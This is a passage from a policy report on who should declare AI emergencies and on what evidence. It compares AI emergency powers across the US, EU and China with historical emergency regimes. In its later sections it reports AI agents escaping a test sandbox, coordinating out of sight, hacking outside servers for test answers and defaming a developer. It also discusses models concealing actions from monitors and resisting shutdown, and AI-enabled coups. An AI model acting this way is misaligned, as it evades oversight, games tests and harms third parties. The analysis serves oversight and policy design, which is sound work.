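Congress could still override whatever California does. The Senate negotiators were considering barring states from enforcing laws about certain catastrophic risks, and the ban might cover a state shutdown law. Obernolte's bill would displace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it does not list shutdown orders. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" and wants states to be free to go further.

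### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union already has a power to remove a model from the market, although the power is not specific to emergencies. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

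Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic and Commerce ended their dispute with a similar bargain, but they had to invent the procedure.

Article 93 sets a loose trigger for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, requiring only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". By contrast, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Article sets no time limit, no conditions for letting the model back and no faster procedure for emergencies. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. A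 recall would also do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

China relies on its general emergency system. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to social security, and grades most of them on four levels of severity. Local governments lead the response, and higher levels take over as the severity rises. Governments can restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might spread the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that China's authorities now list AI incidents among possible catastrophes, so these powers could plausibly apply to an AI company. The law sets no fixed limit on the measures. The government in charge must stop them once it has controlled or removed the threat, but it also decides whether that has happened.

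In 2025 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards added an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide offers companies technical advice on preparing for, classifying and responding to incidents, but gives officials no new powers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Officials could therefore take many AI services offline without anyone declaring an emergency.

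### How the powers compare

In the table, "open" marks a point that a proposal's sponsors have not settled or announced.

| Power | Who declares or orders | Trigger | Time limit | Review | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, in force) | President | Unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | One year, renewable by the president | Courts | Lapse, president's decision or act of Congress |
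| Defense Production Act (US, in force) | President or a delegate | Needs of national defense | None in general for an order | Courts | Official's decision |
| Export control letter, as used in June 2026 (US, in force) | Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, among others | None | License application; lawsuit | Department's decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, July draft) | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two officials | A covered incident has occurred | None | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | No conditions set |
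| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days provisional, 90 days final, renewable on a new finding | Hearing, then district court for final orders | Lapse, court ruling, or required rescission once conditions are met |
| Senate drafts (US) | Open | Model considered unsafe | Open | Federal court | Open |
| SAFE AI Act (US outline) | Open | Serious and immediate danger | Open | Due process promised, details open | Open |
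| California recommendations | State, official open | Emergency in which a company refuses to act | Open | Open | Open |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Measure necessary and appropriate | None | EU courts | Commission's decision or court ruling |
| Emergency Response Law (China, in force) | Local or national government, by severity | Emergency in a listed category | None fixed | No special procedure for AI | Required once the government judges the threat controlled |

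## Who should be able to declare an AI emergency?

In nearly every law and bill compared above, the executive decides that a danger exists and then exercises the resulting powers. Even the two officials whom the Homeland Security Secretary must consult under the AI Kill Switch Act answer to the president. Writers on emergency powers have long recommended that whoever declares an emergency should not gain power from it. Otherwise the declarer has a reason to see emergencies that do not exist and to overlook the end of one that does.

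### The Roman dictator and Rossiter's criteria

The Roman Republic followed this principle for about three centuries. Two consuls, elected each year, normally governed the state and led its armies. In a crisis, one of them named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, including the consul who had named him, so a consul lost power by declaring an emergency. The dictator's authority covered one task, such as fighting a particular war. It expired after six months, as the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt note in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024).

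The Roman dictatorship fell out of use around 200 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after taking Rome by force, and dropped its six-month limit. Julius Caesar eventually held it for life. Both men had armies behind them and in effect appointed themselves.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter started from Rome in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of how Germany, France, Britain and the United States governed through wars and depressions. Two of his eleven criteria for a legitimate emergency regime concern who decides. The people who will hold the emergency powers should never decide when the emergency begins or when it ends. Rossiter also held that nobody should start an emergency without providing for its end. He admitted that governments often broke the rule against self-appointment. Abraham Lincoln broke it, and Rossiter thought that Lincoln had no alternative. Congress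 was not sitting when the Civil War began in April 1861, and the rule only works if somebody else is available to decide.

America's founders knew the Roman model and tried versions of it during the Revolutionary War. According to Lebovitz's *Dictatorship in the American Founding*, they left it out of the Constitution mainly because they thought it unsuited to modern government, and less because they feared concentrated authority. But Justice Robert Jackson's explanation in 1952, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Emergency Powers*, was that the founders suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Levinson and Balkin's article *Constitutional Dictatorship*, which shares Rossiter's title, argues that the modern presidency has acquired elements of a constitutional dictatorship anyway.

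### The executive alone

Most constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency. The share rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, largely because former colonies adopted constitutions of this kind. Many of these leaders need someone else's approval, which 56% of emergency constitutions now require.

The US president's power to decide alone on emergencies is partly an accident. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about another law, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without sending the president something to sign or veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border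 wall that Congress had refused to fund. Majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate voted to end it, but both fell short of two-thirds.

The Cato Institute also describes how this design can harm a small business. In November 2001 the US government froze the accounts of Garad Jama, an American citizen who ran a money-transfer company in Minneapolis, over suspected links to terrorism. Jama could not pay rent or buy groceries. The government dropped the designation for lack of evidence, but only after about nine months and a lawsuit. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, but a small AI developer's experience might be closer to Jama's.

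### The executive first, the legislature within days

The Cato Institute would keep the president's power to declare emergencies but make each declaration expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves it. Canada and France already have similar rules.

Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, the federal cabinet declares the emergency after consulting the provinces, and the emergency powers take effect at once. The government must put a motion to confirm the declaration before both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and the declaration ends if either house votes against it. Each of the Act's four kinds of emergency has a time limit, from 30 days for a public order emergency to 120 for a war. Justin Trudeau's government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against truckers who were blocking border crossings and central Ottawa in protest at Covid rules. Banks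 froze some protesters' accounts, without court orders, before the House of Commons voted. The House confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating.

In France the Council of Ministers can declare a state of emergency by decree, but only Parliament can extend it past 12 days. After the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, Parliament passed an extension within a week, with six votes against in the National Assembly and none in the Senate.

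A French emergency ends after twelve days if Parliament does nothing, whereas a Canadian one continues while Parliament debates, until the emergency reaches its time limit. The French rule protects better against a government that wants to avoid a vote.

Neither rule helps much if the legislature cannot meet. In March 2020 Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the emergency (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *This time is different?*, 2021). A legislature may also be unwilling to reject a declaration. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdoğan's government declared an emergency, and parliament, where his party had a majority, approved it the next day. The government used it to detain thousands of people without trial and dismiss more than 100,000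 public employees (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *State of Emergency*, 2024). Erdoğan also used it to change the constitution and enlarge the president's powers.

### The legislature

Germany has particular reasons to distrust executive declarations. Under the Weimar constitution, the president could issue emergency decrees and the parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel them. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, as Paul von Hindenburg did in July 1930 after it voted down one of his decrees.

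The current German constitution lets the legislature declare a "state of defence" if Germany is under armed attack or faces an imminent threat of one. The government must request it, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must then approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members. Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag while the state of defence lasts. Worldwide, only 15% of emergency constitutions had such a ban in 2017, up from 3.9% in 1979.

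If parliament cannot meet in time, a standing Joint Committee of 48 people, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat, can make the decision instead, again by two-thirds. None of them may be a federal minister. If an attack has begun and even the committee cannot act, the constitution treats the state of defence as having started with the attack. That last provision suits an invasion, which everyone can see, but would not suit a theft of model weights that the victim notices months later. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so the procedure's speed is untested.

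### Several bodies that must agree

The "systemic risk exception" in American banking law is a working example of this design. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with larger deposits may lose money. Congress imposed this rule in 1991 to stop officials from rescuing everyone. The FDIC can depart from it only if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the president. Congress's auditors review the decision afterwards.

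On Thursday 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and California's regulator closed it the next day. New York closed Signature Bank on Sunday. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously that day for the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it, about two days after the first failure. That evening the agencies announced that every depositor at both banks could withdraw their money on Monday.

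Several things made this possible. The boards are small, with five seats at the FDIC and seven at the Federal Reserve. Both agencies already had examiners with access to banks' books, and the reopening of the markets gave them a clear deadline. The FDIC could ask for the extra power but could not grant it to itself. The law also allows no more than three FDIC directors from one party, so on a full board the four votes needed must include someone from outside the president's party. That protection would be weaker if a president could leave seats empty or dismiss members at will.

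Requiring several bodies to agree is a weaker check when they share the same interest, which makes the unanimous votes less reassuring. The Federal Reserve had supervised Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC had supervised Signature, so a disorderly collapse would have embarrassed both. The FDIC later estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks, which had no vote.

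International health law combines the roles in another way, with experts who advise and a director-general of the World Health Organization who declares.

### Different declarers for different grades

A country can have different rules for declaring different kinds of emergency. Spain's constitution has three grades of emergency, and the lower house, the Congress of Deputies, has more say at the start in the grades that grant more drastic powers.

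| Grade | Typical cause | Who declares | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of alarm | Natural disaster, epidemic, loss of essential services | Government | 15 days, longer only if the Congress agrees |
| State of exception | Serious breakdown of public order or institutions | Government, once the Congress has authorized it | 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 |
| State of siege | Force, or a threat of it, against the country or its constitution | An absolute majority of the Congress, on the government's proposal | Set by the Congress |

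The weakness is that the government proposes the grade of emergency and can pick one that is easier to declare. Spain imposed its first Covid lockdown under a state of alarm. In July 2021, more than a year after the lockdown ended, the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that confining people to their homes required a state of exception.

### Which emergency constitutions governments use most

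Bjørnskov and Voigt have done much of the statistical work on how these designs perform. They coded 351 constitutions, current and defunct, on six features and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. Three features concern how easy an emergency is to declare: who declares it, who must approve it and which events qualify. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving the legislature, suspending rights or censoring the media.

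Between 1985 and 2014, at least 137 countries declared an emergency at least once. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rules making it easier to declare an emergency were associated with more declarations after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. They also found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries that had them. This counts against Justice Jackson's theory, although countries without such provisions usually rely on ordinary statutes, which legislators can rewrite more easily.

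The pandemic allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, roughly half the world's total, had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt tracked up to 158 countries day by day, dropping each once it declared, to estimate what made a declaration more likely. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare, in democracies as well as autocracies, while the ease of declaring made no clear difference overall. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant", but their own estimates show that governments were more likely to declare as infections rose, which suggests that both the danger and the prospect of power mattered.

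Governments that could act without declaring an emergency often did. Among democracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers, 79% declared an emergency where leaders had weak powers to rule by decree, but only 41% did where those powers were strong. Autocracies showed no consistent pattern. The June 2026 order, which needed no declaration, fits the pattern among democracies. Strict rules on declaring an AI emergency would therefore achieve little if officials could get the same result through an ordinary power. The FRONTIER Act's ban on using other laws against imminent catastrophic risk is meant to stop officials from doing this.

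Stronger emergency powers do not seem to produce better results. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. More people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjustment for the number of people affected. Human rights also tended to be worse afterwards where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries that concentrate power may also have weaker rescue services or poorer buildings, and this comparison cannot fully separate the explanations. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, but democracies already in trouble may simply declare more emergencies.

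Adding vetoes can also backfire. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. The risk of illegality was higher where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because governments in a hurry skip a step they find too slow. Autocracies broke the rules more often in that sample, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the constitution was more permissive.

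The index used in this research scores constitutions but not statutes, which is a large gap for anyone designing an AI law. America's dozens of national emergencies rest on statutes, and so do most of the AI powers now in force or proposed. The lesson most likely to carry over is that leaders declare emergencies more often when doing so gives them more power, so limiting those powers may restrain them more than requiring one more approval.

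### Evidence, conflicts of interest and coups

Anyone can see a flood, but the evidence that a model has copied itself, or could help someone build a weapon, is usually held by the company that made it. That company has commercial reasons to play down its own problems and play up a rival's. Amazon, whose report prompted the June order, sells its own AI models. An official who decides alone may hear only one account and have nobody to check it with.

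Most legislators would be even worse placed, because they would know only what the executive told them. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht notes that officials already plan to keep secret which models count as frontier models, and expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they can judge the risks. A small standing committee like Germany's, whose members were cleared before any crisis to see secret material, would solve part of this problem. Joint decisions by several agencies could solve more of it, but only if each agency could inspect AI companies for itself, as bank examiners can inspect banks. American agencies see frontier models before release mostly because companies agree to show them.

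The government also has its own interests. It buys AI systems, and a department that depends on a model may be slow to call it dangerous. It can be hostile to a developer too, as the Pentagon was to Anthropic before the June order. Consulting other cabinet members does little about either problem, because they all answer to the same leader. Requiring the legislature to confirm a declaration at least forces the government to give its reasons in front of its opponents, though a loyal majority may accept weak ones. A board with fixed terms and members from both parties would be harder to pressure. Leicht similarly recommends spreading authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators.

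The most serious conflict of interest arises if a declaration lets a leader take over AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make it possible to seize power without the soldiers and officials a coup has needed, who could refuse to cooperate, because AI systems doing their work might not refuse. The report warns about systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. An emergency takeover of an AI company could give a president that exclusive access and end the company's ability to refuse the government, as Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

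This argument is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup, but the use of emergencies to take power is well documented. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, its new president, Rafael Trujillo, used the disaster as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and then ruled for decades.

Fast confirmation by the legislature is a weak defense against a takeover. Seven or twelve days is long enough to copy a model's weights and strip out its safeguards, and a later vote can't reverse that. A vote also works only if the people who control the weapons and the computers obey it, as soldiers did in South Korea in December 2024 after the National Assembly voted down the president's martial law within hours. Germany's requirement of a two-thirds vote before the powers begin offers more protection. Requiring several bodies to agree would also help if the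 president did not control them all.

The official has less to gain from an order that only suspends a model. But if the order suspended every company's best model and exempted the government's own copies, it would also give the government exclusive access to those models. A law could prevent this by applying suspensions to government users on the same terms as everyone else.

### The case for one fast decision-maker

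The strongest reason to let one person decide is speed. If a model is copying itself onto rented computers, each hour spent assembling a board could make containment harder, and a public debate could warn a thief or an attacker. One decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible for a missed emergency, whereas committee members can blame one another. In *The Pandemic Constitution*, Abiri and Guidi (2021) argue that during Covid, courts should at first have deferred to the executive because it was best placed to assess scarce information quickly. They want scrutiny to increase over time, and they oppose such deference, even at first, for measures that restrict political rights or change how democracy works.

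These arguments support a quick first decision more than lasting control. The banking regulators reached a joint decision over a weekend, which would be fast enough for a suspected theft or a worrying test result but might be too slow for a system that is already spreading. Abiri and Guidi's exception also applies to AI, because taking control of the most capable systems could change who holds political power, even if the government presents it as a technical measure.

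A graded system like Spain's could therefore let one official suspend a named model for a few days, require several bodies to agree to anything longer, and require a two-thirds vote of the legislature before the government could take over or operate a company's systems. The grades would depend on the powers the government gains rather than the severity of the danger, since a severe danger may need only a shutdown. Of the American bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the lowest grade, because its provisional orders are short and it gives no power to take over a model. But the Commerce Secretary would issue every order and renewal, and the president can fire the secretary at will.

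## What evidence should trigger each step?

Whoever declares an emergency needs to know how much evidence is enough. Some existing laws and bills set a measurable trigger, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a test score, while others leave the decision to an official's judgment. Some require that harm has already happened, while others let officials act on a risk.

| | Requires harm | Acts on risk |
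|---|---|---|
| Measured | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage (one part of the AI Kill Switch Act) | A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities (developers' safety policies) |
| Judged | "Serious harm to a person's health" (EU AI Act, for incident reports) | "Serious and immediate danger" (SAFE AI Act outline) |

A trigger based on a measured threshold is hard to manipulate, because companies know in advance where the line is and a court can check whether anyone crossed it. But a threshold covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. A trigger based on an official's judgment can cover dangers nobody foresaw, though it also leaves room for the official to act on weak evidence or a grudge, as critics suspected in June.

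Waiting for harm before acting gives firm evidence, and it is sensible for most product faults. It works badly for stolen model weights or a working recipe for a weapon, because by the time anyone dies it may be too late to contain them. Acting on risk means relying on forecasts, some of which will be wrong.

Test scores are the main way people try to measure a risk before it does harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Deciding whether a model has crossed one of the red lines, making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, takes judgment, so the framework pairs that line with specific benchmarks to give testers something to score. Scores measure what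 a model can do but not how people will use it, and a low score may not reliably show even what the model can do. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the model can tell when researchers are testing it, and the evaluators doubt that they would notice if it were lying.

### Weighing the danger against the cost

As a simple rule, officials should take a measure if the loss they expect it to prevent exceeds its cost. The evidence must therefore put the probability that the danger is real above C ÷ (e × L), where C is the cost of the measure, L is the loss if nobody acts, and e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent.

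Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would cause $200 billion in losses and that either a pause or a shutdown would prevent half of them. A short pause of that model costs $2 billion, so officials should order it if they think the danger is more than 2% likely to be real. A long shutdown of every similar model costs $40 billion, so they should order it only if that probability is above 40%. An official could therefore be right to order the pause while believing that the danger is probably not real.

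Suppose the evidence is an alarm, such as a test that flags models able to escape their containment. The test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 5% of safe ones (its false positive rate), and one model in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. It is easy to guess a figure much closer to 90% by overlooking how rare dangerous models are.

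A 15% chance justifies the pause but not the shutdown, so officials could order the pause and run another test during it. If the second test is equally accurate, makes errors unrelated to the first test's and also flags the model, the probability rises to about 77%, which is enough to justify the shutdown. If the second test clears the model, the probability falls to about 1.9%, which is too low to justify even the pause.

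These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. If it were one in 1,000, a model that set off the same alarm would have just under a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the pause would fail the test. Nobody knows the base rate for AI, since developers have built few frontier models and the dangers change with each generation.

The rule also compares each measure only with doing nothing, not with other measures. If the pause and the shutdown each prevented half the loss, the pause would always be better because it is cheaper. If the shutdown prevented 90% and the pause still prevented half, officials should prefer the shutdown only when the probability is above about 48%.

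L is the easiest number to inflate. With a loss of $10 trillion, the $40 billion shutdown is justified at a probability of only 0.8%, a threshold that almost any scare could meet. An official who wants to act can therefore justify it by imagining a bigger disaster. C is easy to understate, particularly when a measure hurts the people defending against the danger or gives the government control of a company's systems. A law could at least require officials to record their estimates as ranges so that others can check them later.

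The June order looks weakest on e, the share of the harm it would prevent. If other models could do the same things, as Anthropic found, withdrawing Fable prevented almost none of the harm that the jailbreak made possible, and the order would not have been justified however likely that harm was. The suspicion about a China-linked group is a better reason for the order, because cutting off that group's access might have prevented a real loss, but nobody outside the government can estimate p, the probability of that loss.

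### How nuclear plants grade their emergencies

American nuclear plants have used graded triggers for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, recognizes four classes of emergency. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines them roughly as follows.

| Class | Condition | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Something could reduce the plant's safety, or there is a security threat | Staff prepare and handle the information systematically |
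| Alert | A substantial loss of safety is possible or under way; any release of radiation would be minimal | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities get current information |
| Site area emergency | Major failures of the functions that protect the public have happened or are likely | Response centers open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take their posts |
| General emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or is about to, or staff have lost physical control of the plant to attackers | Preplanned measures to protect the public begin |

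These definitions leave room for argument, so plants also have "emergency action levels", which are preset readings and events that correspond to a class, such as the pressure in the containment building or how the emergency cooling system responds. The federal rule (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*) requires the operating company to agree on the first set of levels with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and then review the levels with those governments every year.

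Once there are signs that the plant has exceeded an action level, the operators have 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare the emergency. Under the rule, they must not treat this as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid declaring. According to NRC guidance, they then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county, and must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring.

Nuclear operators do use the lower emergency classes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counted 29 unusual events and three alerts at American plants in 2013, and nothing more serious. This fits the decision rule, because declaring an unusual event mostly puts people on notice, so weak evidence is enough, while a general emergency disrupts the lives of everyone nearby and needs much stronger evidence.

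For AI, the most useful feature of this system is that people argue about what counts as an emergency in advance, when nobody is under pressure. The deadline and the requirement that the company itself declare also help. A company has less reason to hide a problem if admitting it early leads to a phone call instead of a shutdown.

The comparison has limits. Engineers understand how reactors fail, and a pressure gauge cannot deceive them. AI developers have no measurements as reliable, and nobody has agreed on action levels for AI. The nuclear rules may also change, since the NRC (2026) proposed on 1 July to make more flexible emergency planning available to all types of reactor.

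### Testing the "covered incident" against 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act has no grades, only the single trigger of a "covered incident". The July draft in the U.S. House of Representatives counts any of four events:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
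- A model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include altering its safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws in a controlled environment simulating real conditions, but it does not define other structured testing. The exclusion makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests, and they would do so less often if each success could trigger an emergency order.

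The OpenAI breach in July began in this kind of test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. They got out of their isolated environment and shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside a software storage service. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

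OpenAI's lawyers could argue that all of this happened during structured testing and so was not a covered incident. The government could answer that red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that OpenAI lost control of the environment once the agents reached the internet. That is a good answer on red-teaming, but the draft doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". Lawmakers could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects systems outside the test. The exclusion might also cover the hacking of real-world systems by Anthropic's and Meta's models during pre-release testing, which Axios reported.

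The definitions also handle unreleased models poorly. The model most responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI 2026). Read narrowly, the draft's $500 million revenue requirement would exclude every unreleased or new model. The sponsors presumably meant the combined revenue of a company's large AI systems, but they should say so.

The thresholds for deaths and damage would not have been met in July, because OpenAI's accounts describe no deaths and no losses on that scale. The triggers for concealment and loss of control could have applied much earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in the storage service. By 26 May, agents had found an unintended way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know about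 the message board or understand its significance.

Training may not count as testing, so a covered incident had arguably occurred in May. If the bill had been law, and the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report by about the middle of June, roughly a month before the breach. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, the 15 days would have started around 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained and announced the attack. According to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. An emergency order at that point would have stopped little, because OpenAI was already ending the test runs.

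A graded system would have handled this better, at least in principle. The unintended internet access in May could have been classed as an unusual event, the agents' administrator access to the storage service on 26 June as an alert, and the entry into another company's servers as a site area emergency. The government would have had more than six weeks' notice before the breach. It is less certain that its officials would have understood the significance any sooner than OpenAI's leaders did.

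The draft's duty to report might not have covered the Australian breach in June, which involved a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance program. Australia's government learned of the breach months later. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the thresholds for deaths and damage would probably not be met here either. The breach could still be a covered incident, depending on what the agent was supposed to be doing and whether it was being tested. Even then, the draft requires reports only to the Homeland Security Secretary, so OpenAI would have had no duty under it to tell Australia.

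Nolan (2026) describes a similar silence about a group of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. The 15-day deadline would have forced earlier disclosure to the US government if the incident counted, but a company that prefers to stay quiet has an incentive to decide that the incident was part of a test.

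Two kinds of emergency fall mostly outside the definition. The list includes a model gaining access to its own weights, but not the theft of those weights by a person or a foreign state. Large-scale misuse would probably qualify only after it had killed ten people or done $100 million in damage, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

### Rules that miss incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines why official triggers overlook AI incidents. It compares the EU AI Act, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It also looks at how health, finance, cybersecurity, nuclear safety and aviation handle incidents. From this, the researchers built a framework for deciding when a country should escalate an AI incident to other governments.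 Declaring an emergency at home is a different decision, but the problems with evidence are much the same.

The framework is a series of questions. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause, and keep doubtful cases open while they look for more evidence. They then escalate immediately in three cases, even if nobody has been hurt: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a dangerous model's weights have been stolen and nobody has confirmed containment; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system.

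For everything else, assessors check whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern and then rate the harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. Severe or catastrophic harm in any category leads to escalation. Lesser harm can also lead to escalation if it is spreading across borders, or if it is permanent and affects other countries. A serious near miss leads to an alert.

The labels on such scales can mislead. On a closely related scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, "minor" includes severe injuries without deaths, a citywide power cut and losses of up to $1 million. Laws also set very different thresholds. A single death is enough for a serious incident under the EU AI Act, while SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Kill Switch Act's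 thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million fall in between. These differences suggest that drafters have no agreed basis for choosing the numbers.

Gomez and colleagues identify three design patterns that lead officials to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft usually cannot see what the thief does next, so it may never be able to confirm that the theft led to harm.

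The second pattern is judging every incident on its own. In January 2026, thousands of users had Grok, xAI's chatbot, produce sexualized images of real people without their consent, at a rate of up to 6,700 an hour. No single image would count as an emergency. The framework addresses this by grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause. The OpenAI agents' unintended internet access in May, the Medicare breach in June and the Hugging Face breach in July all fall within 90 days, so a grouping rule might have connected them if anyone outside OpenAI had known about the first two.

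The third pattern is relying on legal terms that nobody can test quickly. For example, one EU trigger is an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a lawyer might need weeks to establish. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance.

The Kill Switch Act accounts for these patterns only in part. Its triggers for concealment and loss of control do not require harm to have occurred. But it has no way to group incidents, and its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" is hard to test and very broad. In February 2026, for example, an AI coding agent researched and publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Under a literal reading, this could count as a loss-of-control scenario and give the secretary the same power as a mass escape would, though any order would have to be proportionate. Nobody identified the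 agent's operator or the model behind it, so there would also have been no company to receive the order.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The sample is small, and they made the ratings themselves. The harm scale failed on the Grok images and on psychological harm from chatbots. Neither was rated above "substantial", and both qualified only because they crossed borders. The researchers also excluded a case of military targeting by AI as out of scope, even though the framework is supposed to cover every domain. The three immediate triggers look more reliable, and one would have fitted the July breach.

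In July, though, OpenAI would have had to answer the question about control, and it did not know that it had lost control. Gomez and colleagues make a good argument for mandatory reporting, which is that developers control the early evidence. But Hugging Face saw the attack on its own systems before OpenAI did, so a law that collects evidence only from developers would also miss some of it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who could observe each stage of each type of incident. For an escaped model, the list would include victims, cloud companies and the makers of any software the model exploited.

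### What each step should need

The proposal in the table draws on the decision rule, the nuclear system and the incidents of 2026. The more power a step gives officials, the stronger the evidence it requires, and the government has to keep meeting that standard for as long as the power lasts.

| Step | Evidence | Who must supply it |
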